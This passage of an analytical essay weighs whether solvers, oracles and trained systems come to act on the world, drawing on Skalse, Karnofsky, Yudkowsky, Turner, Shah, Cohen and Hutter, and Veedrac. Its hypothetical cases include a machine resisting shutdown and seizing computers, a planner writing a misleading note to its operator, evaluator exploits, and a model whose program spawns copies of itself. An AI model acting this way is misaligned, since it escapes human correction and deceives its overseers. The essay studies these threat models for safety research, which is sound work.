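| Do the same, and take over a second computer | 90% |
| Do all of this, and stop anyone from switching the machine off | 100% |

The problem is as formal as the one about the vans, and its answer is the same in every row. But the chance of finding that answer by the deadline varies, because it depends on the world. Seizing computers helps the machine in the Riemann story in the same way.

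Skalse objects that the argument makes an "unexplained jump" from software that is very good at organising its own computation (solving) to software that acquires resources and removes people (steering). The software will choose one of the last two plans in the table only if such plans are among those it considers, it can work out that they would help, and it has some means of carrying them out. A program that chooses between two orders for going through a list meets none of these conditions, and making it faster doesn't change that.

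Bostrom says only that the software *may* come across such a plan, which is hard to dispute if "sophisticated" already includes knowing about computers and people. Skalse doesn't claim that the jump can never happen, and allows that someone might repair the argument. One commenter suggested that people accept the argument because of evolution, which ran as usual for billions of years until one of its products went to the moon. Skalse replied that evolution selects organisms for how well they steer, not how well they solve problems internally. Evolution therefore gives little reason to expect steering from a system that people have selected only for solving problems.

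### Whether every solver already steers

Gordon Worley argued in a comment on Skalse's post that the distinction holds only if we think of solvers as pure mathematics. His example was a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy every condition on a list. The algorithm is abstract, but it runs on a physical system that someone has arranged to behave like the algorithm. That system produces an answer by changing its own state and the state of whatever it touches. Worley concluded that every solver is already steering, and that only guardrails keep it to a small part of the world. A solver might get past them through side effects, or because people gradually widen its task.

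A computer can affect its surroundings without steering them. Every computer warms the room, draws current and gives off radio waves, but as another commenter replied, a system steers only if it systematically brings about a certain state of its environment. The van solver's processor warms the room a little, but it doesn't work harder to bring the temperature back up if someone opens a window. A third commenter imagined an enormous computer that solves a formal problem by brute force, and said it could be as strong a solver as anyone likes without steering anything. The same commenter noted an exception, since scoring a candidate might involve running a program that does steer.

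Skalse had anticipated this kind of objection in the post, and asked readers to compare a machine that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. Both are physical and change the state of their own hardware, yet they plainly differ. Power doesn't explain the difference, since the machine that doesn't resist might even be the better solver.

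I think this comparison shows that the two senses are different, but it doesn't show which machine a developer will end up with. Suppose the machine that allows people to switch it off solves 100 problems an hour and runs for 8 hours a day, while the one that resists being switched off solves 80 an hour and runs for all 24. The first solves 800 problems a day and the second solves 1,920. A developer will keep the machine that resists if they compare problems solved per day, but the other if they compare the time per problem.

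Worley's objection is still a useful warning to designers, because physical leaks like the one in Yudkowsky's password example are common. But in that example a human attacker had to look for the leak and use it; the machine didn't time its replies to reveal anything. Similarly, a solver's stray radio waves become a world route only if something favours outputs or computations because of what those waves do.

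Skalse agrees that people should examine how well the distinction between solving a formal problem and acting on the world holds in each case. Worley worries that people will hear "it's only a solver" and stop examining. The claim that all solvers are already steering the world is a poor general forecast, but checking what a particular solver can affect is a sound planning rule and takes little effort.

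### When a search looks for the fastest program

A commenter gave a better reply to Skalse by filling in the step that Bostrom had left out. In the commenter's example, a search goes through possible programs, predicts which would solve the user's problem soonest, and runs that one. One program might send currents through the computer in a pattern that emits radio waves, use these to reach a nearby router, break into a bank account over the internet, and order better hardware for someone to deliver and plug in. If the calculation would then finish sooner than on the old machine, the search would run this program.

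The search in this story steers events outside the computer because its criterion, the time until an answer arrives, depends on them, although nobody gave it a goal concerning the outside world. Skalse answered that an optimisation algorithm inside a system need not be very intelligent or have access to all the system's information about the world, and that the outcome depends on the design. The commenter replied that the program might work out its own picture of the world, using its hardware as a crude sensor.

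The commenter also proposed blocking this route by counting the program's steps, as complexity theory does, instead of timing it on a real machine. Suppose an ordinary program needs a billion steps, and new hardware would run it ten times faster. The detour through the bank would reduce the total running time if it took less time than the new hardware saved. But it would increase the step count, because the program would still need a billion steps on the new hardware, in addition to those it spent on radio waves and banking.

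So the reply works against any search that picks programs by real elapsed time, provided that such a program exists and the search can tell that it would be faster. It fails against a search that picks by a fixed count of steps. Whether a search has a reason to act on the world can therefore depend on what looks like a minor detail, which a programmer might choose without thinking about safety.

### Tool AI

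The dispute predates Skalse's post. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky considered the common suggestion that a superintelligent AI could be safe if it only answered questions. People told him that such an AI would need no goals because it wouldn't be trying to do anything. He replied that it would need goals to decide how to think. It has to choose what to learn, make sense of its data, pick one answer out of a huge space of possible ones, and perhaps improve its own code. All of this takes what he calls a powerful optimisation process, whether or not anyone uses the word "goal".

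That is a good argument that an oracle must be a strong solver, but by itself it doesn't show that an oracle must steer. Skalse lists the essay among those in which the intended sense is at least sometimes unclear.

*Dreams of Friendliness* also considers giving an AI an infinite penalty for any effect on the world other than its answers. Yudkowsky points out that no physical machine could avoid the penalty. A spinning hard drive pulls very slightly on everything around it, and small disturbances can grow into large ones. Every option then scores minus infinity, so the AI can't use the penalty to choose between them. This defeats that design, but a linear-program solver doesn't need a rule against affecting the world, because its score is not defined in terms of the world. A commenter recalled that programmers once made bulky hard drives creep across the floor and raced them. The drives went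 somewhere in particular because people wrote programs for that purpose. Yudkowsky said that making an oracle work as intended was a large and difficult problem, not that an oracle was impossible.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this left out the main possibility. He made his case in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), and a reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one. Users who don't like it can change the settings and ask again, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into driving that way.

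According to Karnofsky, a *tool* and an *agent* differ in one line of their instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool displays it with its likely results and some alternatives. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows, which he thought was possible for nearly all existing software. He answered the objection that a tool might take dangerous steps to gather data by saying that it would treat its data as fixed, and could recommend collecting more if that would help.

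He was right that displaying a plan and carrying it out are separate steps. But a tool that calculates which action would maximise P is quite different from the van solver, because it selects the action for its predicted effects on the world. Rohin Shah made a similar point about SAT solvers in a comment on Skalse's post. If someone encoded how the world works in a SAT formula and asked for the actions that would achieve some goal, he wrote, the solver would look like a system that steers. Another commenter asked about a solver that only found the plan and didn't execute it, and Shah said that this felt more like solving. I think the search has no reason to act while it calculates, but its output is dangerous or safe in the way that a plan is. Christiano's second call to Opt has the same structure.

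Yudkowsky first responded to Karnofsky in a comment under the original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Someone had suggested that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. Yudkowsky said he didn't believe this, but claimed that a tool that goes wrong would look much like an agent that goes wrong, because the mathematics inside matters rather than the English label. He didn't entirely deny that tools might be safer.

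His full answer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), goes through a short program Karnofsky had written to show what he meant. The program scores every possible action and reports the best. Yudkowsky objects that real planners can't check every action, and that Google Maps doesn't check every route. A programmer might use weighted A*, which guarantees only that the route it returns is no longer than a known multiple of the shortest. If that multiple is 1.5 and the shortest route is 60 kilometres, the method may return any route of up to 90 kilometres, and details of the algorithm determine which. In the terms used for the delivery plans, the method has a great deal of free choice.

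According to the reply, a tool would have to invent new methods to solve harder problems. Computer scientists took about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20. A tool that improved on human results like these would have to do original research and write its own code. A commenter contrasted this with a chess program, which runs a fixed algorithm on a narrow representation of a board. A system that spends a long time on research and writes new programs for its own experiments would be much more effective and potentially much riskier. Karnofsky's tool then starts to resemble the search for the fastest program.

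Yudkowsky's strongest point is about reporting the plan, which looks like the easiest step. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of positions. If a user asks for something more readable, the tool needs a way to choose among possible explanations. If it chooses the one it predicts will have the best effect on the user's beliefs, the user has become a route by which it acts on the world.

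Karnofsky answered in the comments that a tool could display its plan and answer questions about it by fixed procedures that don't maximise anything, as ordinary software does. That would remove this route to acting on the world. Yudkowsky doubted that fixed procedures could make an alien planning method understandable, and pointed out that people often can't say why a trained neural network gives a particular output. Karnofsky replied that programmers have regularly built interfaces that let users understand calculations they could never follow directly. By then they were disagreeing about how useful a tool with a fixed display could be, and neither had shown that such a tool would act on the world.

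A participant in a 2014 discussion of Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, observed that Google Maps can be described as having the goal of arranging the pixels on a screen to show the shortest route. Any two states of the world with the same pixels would satisfy that goal equally well. Whether tools have goals therefore matters less than it seems to, since a goal that concerns only the pixels gives no reason to prefer one state of the roads to another.

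### An oracle with no concept of itself

Unlike a linear-program solver, a system that answers questions about medicine or politics needs a model of the world. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, suggested in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) that such a system could still be unaware of itself. His oracle would learn to predict missing pieces of data from the internet and build a model of the world in which nothing is marked as "me". It might learn from the news that an AI project is using a certain supercomputer in Mexico without ever concluding that it is that project.

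To get a cure for cancer, the oracle's users would ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years, and then try the treatment themselves. Byrnes argued that such a system couldn't manipulate people or protect itself. To do either on purpose, it would have to connect its own operations, such as writing a 0 into a register, with their consequences, such as a programmer reading the 0 and reacting. The oracle might know a good deal about programmers, but its model wouldn't include its own operations.

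A commenter agreed that an oracle like this would probably be safe from such problems, but said that nobody knew how to build one. A system that affects the world can often predict it better if it knows that it does. Training for accurate prediction may therefore produce the self-knowledge that the design is meant to exclude, and the commenter saw no way to tell in advance whether it would. Byrnes had to correct two of his own examples. He had claimed that any program is self-unaware if it takes an input, runs without further contact with the world and returns an output. His other example was an idealised computer that searches for the best predictive program, but the program it finds might have a concept of itself even if the search does not.

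Within weeks, Byrnes himself had become more doubtful. In a comment on *Two senses of “optimizer”*, he described how a system that is good at spotting patterns might notice that it has a kind of memory and a way of building models, recognise these from articles about AI, and hypothesise that it is an AI running on a computer. He wanted a strict barrier between information about the world and information about the system's own thinking, but he hadn't found a way to build one. His proposal identifies something that would make an oracle safer, but it is unproven as a design.

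His argument is much stronger for programs that have no model of the world. A chess program looks many moves ahead, but it considers only positions on a board, so its planning stays in what Byrnes calls "Algorithm Land". Physically, a brilliant chess move is just another pattern of switching transistors. If a different pattern sent a radio message, it would be a pointless series of operations in chess terms. The program can't arrive at that pattern by planning to send a message, because nothing in its search represents radios, messages or people.

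A commenter replied that a program might still find physical tricks by chance. It could read the same memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change, or vary the speed of a fan to send a signal to a nearby phone. When Byrnes asked for an example of a catastrophe that needed no planning about the world, the commenter imagined a program that tries to fill memory with zeros. It finds a security flaw by accident and gains access to more memory. It then floods the internet to get zeros back from other computers, and after several more lucky steps produces enough radiation to kill everyone.

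This story needs a great deal of luck, and it also changes the problem. A program that scores a point for every zero in any memory it can reach does gain from more memory. But if its task is to put zeros in 1,000 particular cells, it has the highest possible score once it has done so, and the rest of the world's computers can't raise it. Chess is like the second task, because the rules determine how good a move is. A physical trick would matter only if it changed the figure that the program uses to compare moves. A trick that did so by corrupting memory would be an evaluator exploit, which wouldn't require access to anyone else's device.

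### The conditions under which the view is right

This view requires the problem to be formal and stay fixed. Buying a lot of copper, for example, changes the answer to "What will copper cost next month?" In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen points out that changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer, because a simplified or controlled process is easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) warns that an oracle scored on accuracy could likewise gain from forecasts that shape events. Neither can happen with a formal constraint such as 3a + 2b ≤ 11, because acting on the world doesn't change which values satisfy it.

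The search must also have no model of the machine it runs on. The world can affect how soon an answer arrives even when it can't change the answer. To plan how to get more computers or fewer interruptions, a search has to represent itself as a program that runs on a computer and that people can interrupt. Bostrom's self-managing software has such a model, but a standard linear-program solver doesn't.

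Finally, neither the answer nor the program that finds it must be selected for its effects on the world. This is necessary because trial and error can work without a model of the world. As one commenter on Skalse's post put it, a black box that optimises for performance may stumble on an effective way of dealing with its surroundings. In the delivery firm, choosing plans by the ledger has this effect even though the solver has no model of the operators. Training can have a similar effect if it rewards a system for the effects of its outputs.

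To state this last condition exactly, let w be the state of everything outside the evaluator, and let s(x, w) be the number that determines whether the search returns x. The condition holds if s(x, w) is the same for every w that x, or the work of finding x, could bring about. In the van problem, s is 3a + 2b regardless of w. In the delivery firm example, s is the ledger figure, which for Plan C is 130 if the operator reads the note and 60 if not. The same test applies to choosing a program, where s might be a step count or a clock time.

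When all three conditions hold, the weaker form of the conservative assumption requires only that the evaluator be correct. Under the stronger form, ties like the one between Plans D and E are still dangerous. A programmer can check the three conditions for a linear-program solver by reading its code. The training data of a system that has learned from most of the internet includes many descriptions of computers and the people who switch them off, and nobody can yet confirm by reading the system's code that it has no model of its own machine.

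## The view that trained systems are not maximisers and should not be planned for as such

Some researchers think the conservative assumption is wrong even for trained systems that know a lot about the world. They accept that a true maximiser with that much knowledge would be dangerous, but deny that training produces one or that anyone has to build one.

### The mother and the two children

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing with Garrett Baker, described a common design in which an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* scores them. Turner uses the term *grader optimisation* for cases where the actor's main or only aim is a high score from the grader. He explains the problem with a parable about a mother whose son keeps getting into trouble at school.

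In one version of Turner's thought experiment, a mother makes her son care intensely about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls him "evaluation-child". In the other version, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and he is called "value-child". At first the two behave alike. But evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, and as he gets cleverer he learns its quirks. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model rates plans that keep him near the gym slightly higher, and he works a little less to be there. Much later he finds that if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns a rating of 10 million, when good behaviour gets an 8 or a 9.

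Value-child never looks for such a plan, because scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work. He even tries to keep his values from drifting, since a future self who cared less about work would do less of it.

The blackboard plan is an evaluator exploit. It takes advantage of a flaw in the boy's model of his mother, so the real mother never has to see the symbols. Turner doubts that anyone will find a grading rule that a superintelligent actor can't fool, even for aims as simple as making diamonds or moving a single strawberry. He blames the design rather than the choice of aim, because simple aims fare no better than complicated ones.

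He does not object to evaluations that serve some other aim. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun wants to have fun. He would turn down a plan that only tricked him into expecting fun, while someone whose sole aim was a high rating for fun would accept it.

A commenter used GPT-3, an early language model, to illustrate how much the method of choosing matters. Suppose we want an essay of 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) praising a company. We could ask GPT-3 for five essays and keep the one that a second program rates as most positive. Or we could search every possible essay for the one with the best rating, with some penalty for improbable text. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are more than 10^2,800 possible essays. The commenter expected the first method to give a reasonable essay and the second to give the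 word "good" repeated to the end.

The main objection to Turner was that nobody can do without a grader. One commenter thought human brains choose plans more or less by optimising a grader's output, and that no generally intelligent machine could avoid doing so. Value-child has to judge what counts as hard work, and a strong search could find the plans he misjudges most. Considering only two or three plans doesn't remove the problem, because something has to produce those plans, presumably not at random.

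Turner's side answered that an AI that cares about diamonds makes diamonds, while one that cares about a grader's output makes whatever produces that output, even if the grader is trying to measure diamonds. Rohin Shah replied that two gaps between what people want and what a system pursues aren't always worse than one, because it depends on how wide the gaps are.

Turner gives a good reason to doubt that every capable system will look for flaws in its own standards. His argument is a weaker objection to the planning rule, because both children behave alike while their mother can still correct them. The delivery firm would have the same difficulty telling two planners apart. A planner whose goal was to deliver parcels would never write Plan C's note to the operator, but one whose only goal was a good ledger might also submit honest plans for months, until it understood the operator well enough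 to write such a note.

How a system was trained doesn't settle which child it resembles. In *reinforcement learning*, developers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Turner thinks that a system trained this way won't necessarily aim for the score. Whether he is right matters more now than it did in 2022, because developers rely far more on reinforcement learning with scored tasks.

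### Shah's case against building the adversary

Under *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Shah wrote that developers would ideally build AI systems that try to do what people want. Failing that, they could limit how powerful the systems become, or not build them. He said that trying to secure a machine that is hostile and far stronger than its makers "should be the last approach".

He accepts that this still calls for some of the care that security engineers take. If developers rely on a detector to catch adversaries before they develop, it must hardly ever miss. But it only has to cope with accidents, because no adversary exists yet to work against it. A detector that misses one fault in 10,000 protects well against random faults, but badly against an opponent who can try 10,000 variations and use whichever gets through.

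Shah also thinks developers would give up on a machine with a simple, explicit goal well before it reached human intelligence, because it would keep breaking common-sense rules. He expects successful systems to behave more as if they were unsure of their goal. This would discourage extreme choices, since extreme outcomes tend to be good for only a few goals.

For example, suppose a system considers ten readings of its instructions equally likely. An ordinary plan scores 7 on every reading, while an extreme plan scores 30 on one reading and 0 on the other nine. A system certain of that one reading would pick the extreme plan, but the uncertain system picks the ordinary plan because the extreme one averages only 3. If the extreme plan scored 100 on its best reading, however, it would average 10, and the uncertain system would pick it. Shah's partial answer is that systems that learn from human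 conventions will probably also learn human caution about risk. He adds that some constraints are easy to learn, for instance that people don't want to die.

Finally, Shah hopes that AI systems will fail in ways that reveal dangers developers hadn't imagined, without causing an existential catastrophe. In AI Impacts' August 2019 interview, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave an "extremely rough" estimate of 90% that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimising against people, even without extra effort from people working to protect the long-term future. His main reason was that gradual development would let researchers correct problems as they appeared. Even on this optimistic forecast, the remaining 10% risk would justify very expensive precautions if they removed much of it.

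Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Yudkowsky wouldn't want safety to depend on avoiding such adversaries even if he thought avoiding them was easy, which he doesn't. He would want a method that still worked if developers ended up with far more capability than they intended. Another participant compared this to computer security, where no expert would accept "I'm sure nothing like that will ever happen" as a step in showing that a system is secure.

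Capability can grow too fast for developers to correct faults even without the sudden jumps that people often take this dispute to be about. Suppose developers need six weeks to notice, understand and fix a fault. By the time they finish, the system is about 8% more capable if its capability doubles every year, and 64 times more capable if it doubles every week. In an interview quoted under *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Yudkowsky said that even a year would be a very short time. He pointed to AlphaZero, a program that surpassed centuries of human learning about Go in less than a day, without studying any human games.

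Shah acknowledged that his whole comment assumed continuous progress, and that he would be much less optimistic if someone persuaded him otherwise. He was mainly offering a forecast, while Bensinger objected to making safety depend on that forecast, so both could be right. Shah's reply that more robust methods take extra time and effort is relevant to the planning rule, but it matters little where a precaution takes little of either.

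### Does training produce a search?

Researchers also disagree about whether trained networks search at all. Hubinger and colleagues gave the standard reason to expect that some will. Training tends to favour compact solutions, and a search can be very compact, because a network that can look for a good action doesn't have to store an answer for every situation.

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, replies that a compact program may be extremely slow. *Bogosort*, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items. Human programmers like short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. Vendrov says that *gradient descent*, the usual method of training a network, does not favour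 short programs in this way. It adjusts the network's numerical settings, or parameters, a little at a time. The network's design limits how much it can calculate, and training adjusts the parameters to make the best use of that limited calculation.

He imagines a network that can take 50 steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, or 5 billion in total. If scoring one delivery plan took 50 million of these operations, the network could score at most 100 plans, and doing so would leave no computation for other work. It might do better with rules of thumb that lead straight from a situation to an answer.

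Vendrov allows that search may have the advantage in randomly generated mazes, where there are few shortcuts to learn, and that future training methods might favour short programs more strongly. His argument also applies only to systems that compare candidates, and a system can steer an outcome without doing so, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room.

John Wentworth (2022) argues in *What’s General-Purpose Search* that this picture of search is too narrow. Someone planning a trip to the shops notices that time is their tightest constraint, finds a free hour, and picks a shop near wherever they will be, rather than listing hundreds of complete trips and scoring each one. Many hard problems become easier when most constraints are temporarily set aside. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a rough guide to which passage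 to try next. That guide works for many starting points and exits, so a network could learn it once and use it for many goals.

A general search can also call itself. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first use the same procedure to find one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. One procedure that accepts many goals can replace many specialised ones and needs fewer parameters. The other parameters can vary without changing what the network does, so a larger share of possible settings produces the general search, and training is more likely to find one of them. Wentworth expects training to produce a general search if the network is flexible enough and its training problems are varied enough.

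Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about the word "search". Vendrov says that human problem-solvers directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, which he doesn't consider very search-like, while Wentworth does call this search. The conservative assumption depends more on how high the chosen option scores than on how many options the system compared. One of Vendrov's examples is Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard way of solving simultaneous equations, which returns the exact solution without comparing candidates. Similarly, a network made entirely of rules of thumb could arrive at Plan C if training had strengthened whatever rules led to high figures in the ledger.

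Neither post reports an experiment that would settle the matter. Vendrov's premise of a fixed budget has also become weaker, because many newer models write out long passages of reasoning before they answer, which gives them far more steps than one pass through the network allows. He gives a reason to doubt the forecast that trained networks contain an explicit maximiser, but this is a weak argument against the planning rule, since he grants that a sufficiently capable system could be lethal without any search. Wentworth's view is encouraging in one respect, because if the search accepts many different goals, developers might be able to find it inside the network and give it a better one.

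### Copying people

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even strong optimisation in training is safe if its target is to make a system indistinguishable from people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. More powerful training makes the imitation better, so it should make this outcome less likely.

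Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over the rest. One starts from Yudkowsky's point that good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to think about. The argument is that the part making those decisions aims to predict accurately, and might do that best by seizing the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever observed its decisions affecting the calculation it belongs to, so the simplest model that fits its experience is one in which they affect nothing else. They argue that knowing a lot about the Earth wouldn't correct this model, because that knowledge covers at most what the computer actually does. To choose between actions, the part would also need to know what would follow from actions the computer never takes.

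This is a more careful version of Byrnes's hope for an oracle with no concept of itself. It depends on a claim about which model is simpler, and on training never exposing the system to the effects of its own choices on the world. A model that learns by running programs and browsing websites is exposed to such effects.

Another argument, adapted from Hubinger and colleagues, is that a hidden planner might imitate people faithfully during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursue its own goal. Cohen and Hutter point out that during training such a planner would only approve the work of whatever part does the imitating. They argue that training should therefore replace the planner with something simpler or more useful, but admit that this argument is not conclusive.

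One argument, which they trace to Krueger, is that an imitator might mistakenly learn to do a task as well as possible rather than as a person would, because the first is often the simpler idea. They reply that a machine clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones, since no person has ever seized the world just to make sure that a task succeeded. They give a similar answer to the worry that an imitator might end up continuing a story about an AI that conquers the world. A human author couldn't write a plan that would really work, so a good imitation of that author couldn't either.

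The argument is persuasive about extinction, but people also cause smaller harms. Suppose one human delivery plan in a million contains a misleading note like Plan C's. An imitator that writes one plan a day would produce such a note about once every 2,700 years. If the firm asked for a million plans and kept the one with the highest ledger figure, its chance of getting a misleading note would be about 63%, provided that such a note gives a plan the highest figure. The imitator is no worse than before, but the firm is now using it as part of a maximiser.

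Reinforcement learning on scored tasks can likewise move a model away from imitation. Cohen and Hutter distinguish the two, saying that reinforcement learners' actions are selected to maximise reward, even when the learners could work out what people want. Their conclusion therefore doesn't extend to a model that developers first train to imitate people and then train to score well. It does give designers a planning rule, which is to stop at imitation training if they can do without the abilities that further training would add.

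### The security mindset and machine learning

In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, the machine learning researcher Quintin Pope argues that intuitions from computer security, which underlie much of the case for the planning rule, are not a good guide to how hard it is to align AI.

People who share this view point out that trained networks tolerate changes that would ruin a rocket or an ordinary program. One wrong bit can crash a program, but removing some of a network's parameters at random usually does little harm, and doubling a model's size can make it work better. One commenter complained that AI safety researchers had adopted the suspicion of security researchers without their standard of proof. Security researchers give credit for demonstrating a flaw, the commenter argued, but hardly anyone had demonstrated the feared failures of AI outside toy systems.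 People who list every possible disaster also get credit later for the few that happen, while everyone forgets the rest.

Another commenter replied that this misunderstands the security mindset. Schneier's habit of asking how something could fail applies to a bottle of SmartWater as well as to software, and it doesn't depend on how fragile programs are.

Surviving random damage is also weak evidence that a system would survive damage that somebody has chosen. Suppose a network gives a score to a small picture of 784 pixels, and brightening any one pixel by 0.01 raises or lowers the score by 0.01. If we brighten or darken every pixel by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.28. If we instead pick the direction for each pixel that raises the score, the score rises by 7.84, 28 times as much. An input that someone has altered like this to fool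 a network is called an *adversarial example*.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that all contemporary machine learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack. Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in such attacks, says in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that it is easy to make models work "arbitrarily poorly in settings that matter", despite hundreds or even thousands of papers on defences. Commenters add that simple strategies have beaten superhuman Go programs.

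These failures are strong evidence that a neural network used to score the outputs of a search will very probably have exploits, and designers should plan for them. The failures are weaker evidence that a trained system will look for exploits without being told to, because in these cases people or their attack programs searched for them.

Pope's advice is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". This is sensible, but it requires an evaluator that can recognise a bad action. Plan C has the best figure in the delivery firm's ledger, and researchers have measured current models gaming their scores. A reader also objected that Pope seems to assume the people who build an AI want it to be safe.

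Critics of the conservative assumption can point to the systems that have behaved well. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued that AI models are much more psychologically complex than theories of power-seeking suggest. One critic of his argument replied that those theories describe economics, biology and many conflicts between people, and that it is no coincidence if they fail to describe systems that aren't yet very powerful. Another commenter compared weak AI systems to kittens, which are safe to annoy only because they are small.

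This answer could explain away any amount of good behaviour, so it needs its own test. If it is right, stronger models should use exploits or act on the world to raise f(x) more often than weaker models given the same task and opportunities. If Shah is right, models that understand people better should do so less often.

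## How the choice of x can come to depend on its effects in the world

A search's choice of x can depend on x's effects in the world only if the set-up contains a route from those effects back to the choice. Designers can learn a good deal about whether such a route exists before they run anything, by drawing a diagram of what affects what.

### A path from the answer to the score

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a *causal influence diagram* to test what a search could have an incentive to control. The designer draws one node for the decision, one for the score and one for each part of the world that might matter, and adds an arrow wherever one node directly affects another. A search can have an incentive to control a part of the world only if arrows lead from the decision to that part and from there to the score.

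At the delivery firm, the decision is the plan and the score is the figure in the ledger. The plan affects the program's output, which affects the ledger. The plan's notes affect what the operator believes, which also affects the ledger, so the operator is on a path from the plan to the score. The plan affects the traffic outside the hospital too, but no arrow leads from the traffic to the ledger. If the manager removes the notes field, the arrow from the plan to the operator's beliefs disappears and the only path left runs through the program. That path still allows Plan B, because the test treats a faulty program and a gullible operator alike. The designer has to mark which nodes belong to the evaluator.

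To define this exactly, suppose the search makes the best decision, but one part of the world responds as if it had chosen something else. If the expected score changes, the search has an *instrumental control incentive* on that part of the world. For example, Plan C gets 130 in the ledger. Suppose the firm still receives Plan C, but the operator believes whatever they would have believed after reading Plan A. They then copy the program's 60, so the score changes and the search has an incentive to control the operator's beliefs. Now suppose the firm receives Plan C, but the hospital street is as crowded as it would be under Plan E. The ledger still shows 130, so the search has no incentive to control the street.

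Everitt and colleagues prove that if the diagram is right and has no such path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. If there is a path, some set of numbers would create the incentive, but the real numbers might not. For example, the firm's operators might always copy the program's figure, whatever the notes lead them to believe. A path therefore shows a designer what to plan for, but it is weak evidence about what any particular search will do.

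The guarantee covers only incentives. Even if every top-scoring plan blocked the hospital street, the blockage would be a side effect, but it would delay ambulances just as much as an intended one.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives from intentions. An incentive exists if the best policies would gain or lose from control over something, while an intention depends on why the agent chose its policy. Both require that the thing can affect the score. A designer can check for incentives before the search exists, so incentives are more useful for planning.

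Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, require the designer to know the causes involved, and are poorly suited to causes that change over time. If the designer forgets an arrow, the diagram gives false reassurance. The builder of Yudkowsky's password machine, for instance, would have drawn an arrow for the content of each reply but none for its timing. The diagram also has to match the choice the search actually makes. If the firm picks one day's plan and scores it on a fixed map, other drivers' habits don't matter. But if it picks a month of plans together and scores them by real travel times, Monday's plan can change those habits and so raise Tuesday's score.

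### When people or instruments produce the score

The most familiar way for the choice of x to depend on its effects in the world is through the person or instrument that produces the score. For this to happen, the output must reach that person or instrument before the score is final, and some outputs must raise the score by changing what the person believes or what the instrument reads.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends posts and earns a point for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system might get more clicks by first showing posts that stir up strong emotions. It might do this even though nobody asked it to change the user's opinions, because its score depends on them.

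Their remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from what the user originally liked. The system can then raise its score by choosing posts the user would like, but not by changing the user's opinions. This works only if the separate model accurately predicts the original user's clicks. If it is trained on data from people who have already read a stream of provocative posts, its predictions will include the effect of those posts. The designers could instead train it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post.

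The path is harder to cut when the designer wants the search to affect the world. Suppose the delivery firm stops trusting its map and scores each plan by what trackers in the vans record. A plan can now score well only by sending real vans out on the roads, so the firm intends there to be a path from the plan through the vans to the score. But a plan that sends the vans through a long tunnel, where the trackers lose their signal, also scores well. Good driving and lost signals affect the score along the same arrows, so they look the same in the diagram.

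### When someone runs the answer

An output can also be a plan or a program. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac tells a story about a text-prediction model that seems to lack everything people fear in an AI. It has no wants, no memory, and no information about the computer it runs on. Each time it runs, it can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought.

A model's owner asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and then runs all of that code. The model has to invent the command for contacting itself because it has no information about how it is run. It can write this program without a secret plan, using only the knowledge that such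 models exist and can write simple code, and that trying many ideas at once is a good way to get paperclips.

The owner in the story reads the program and doesn't run it, but Veedrac imagines what might have happened if it had run. The program might have crashed, or placed a dozen orders for paperclips. Or one copy of the model might have identified poor coordination as a problem and written code to fix it. Other copies might have improved on the fix, until a large and growing system was pursuing paperclips with great skill. The original model would be no cleverer than before and would still have no goals.

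Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from very good answers, and that agents are dangerous mainly because they are such an effective way to achieve so many goals. If the owner forbids programs that call the model, the next-best answer is a program that calls a different model. If the owner asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the best advice may involve inventing machines that copy themselves.

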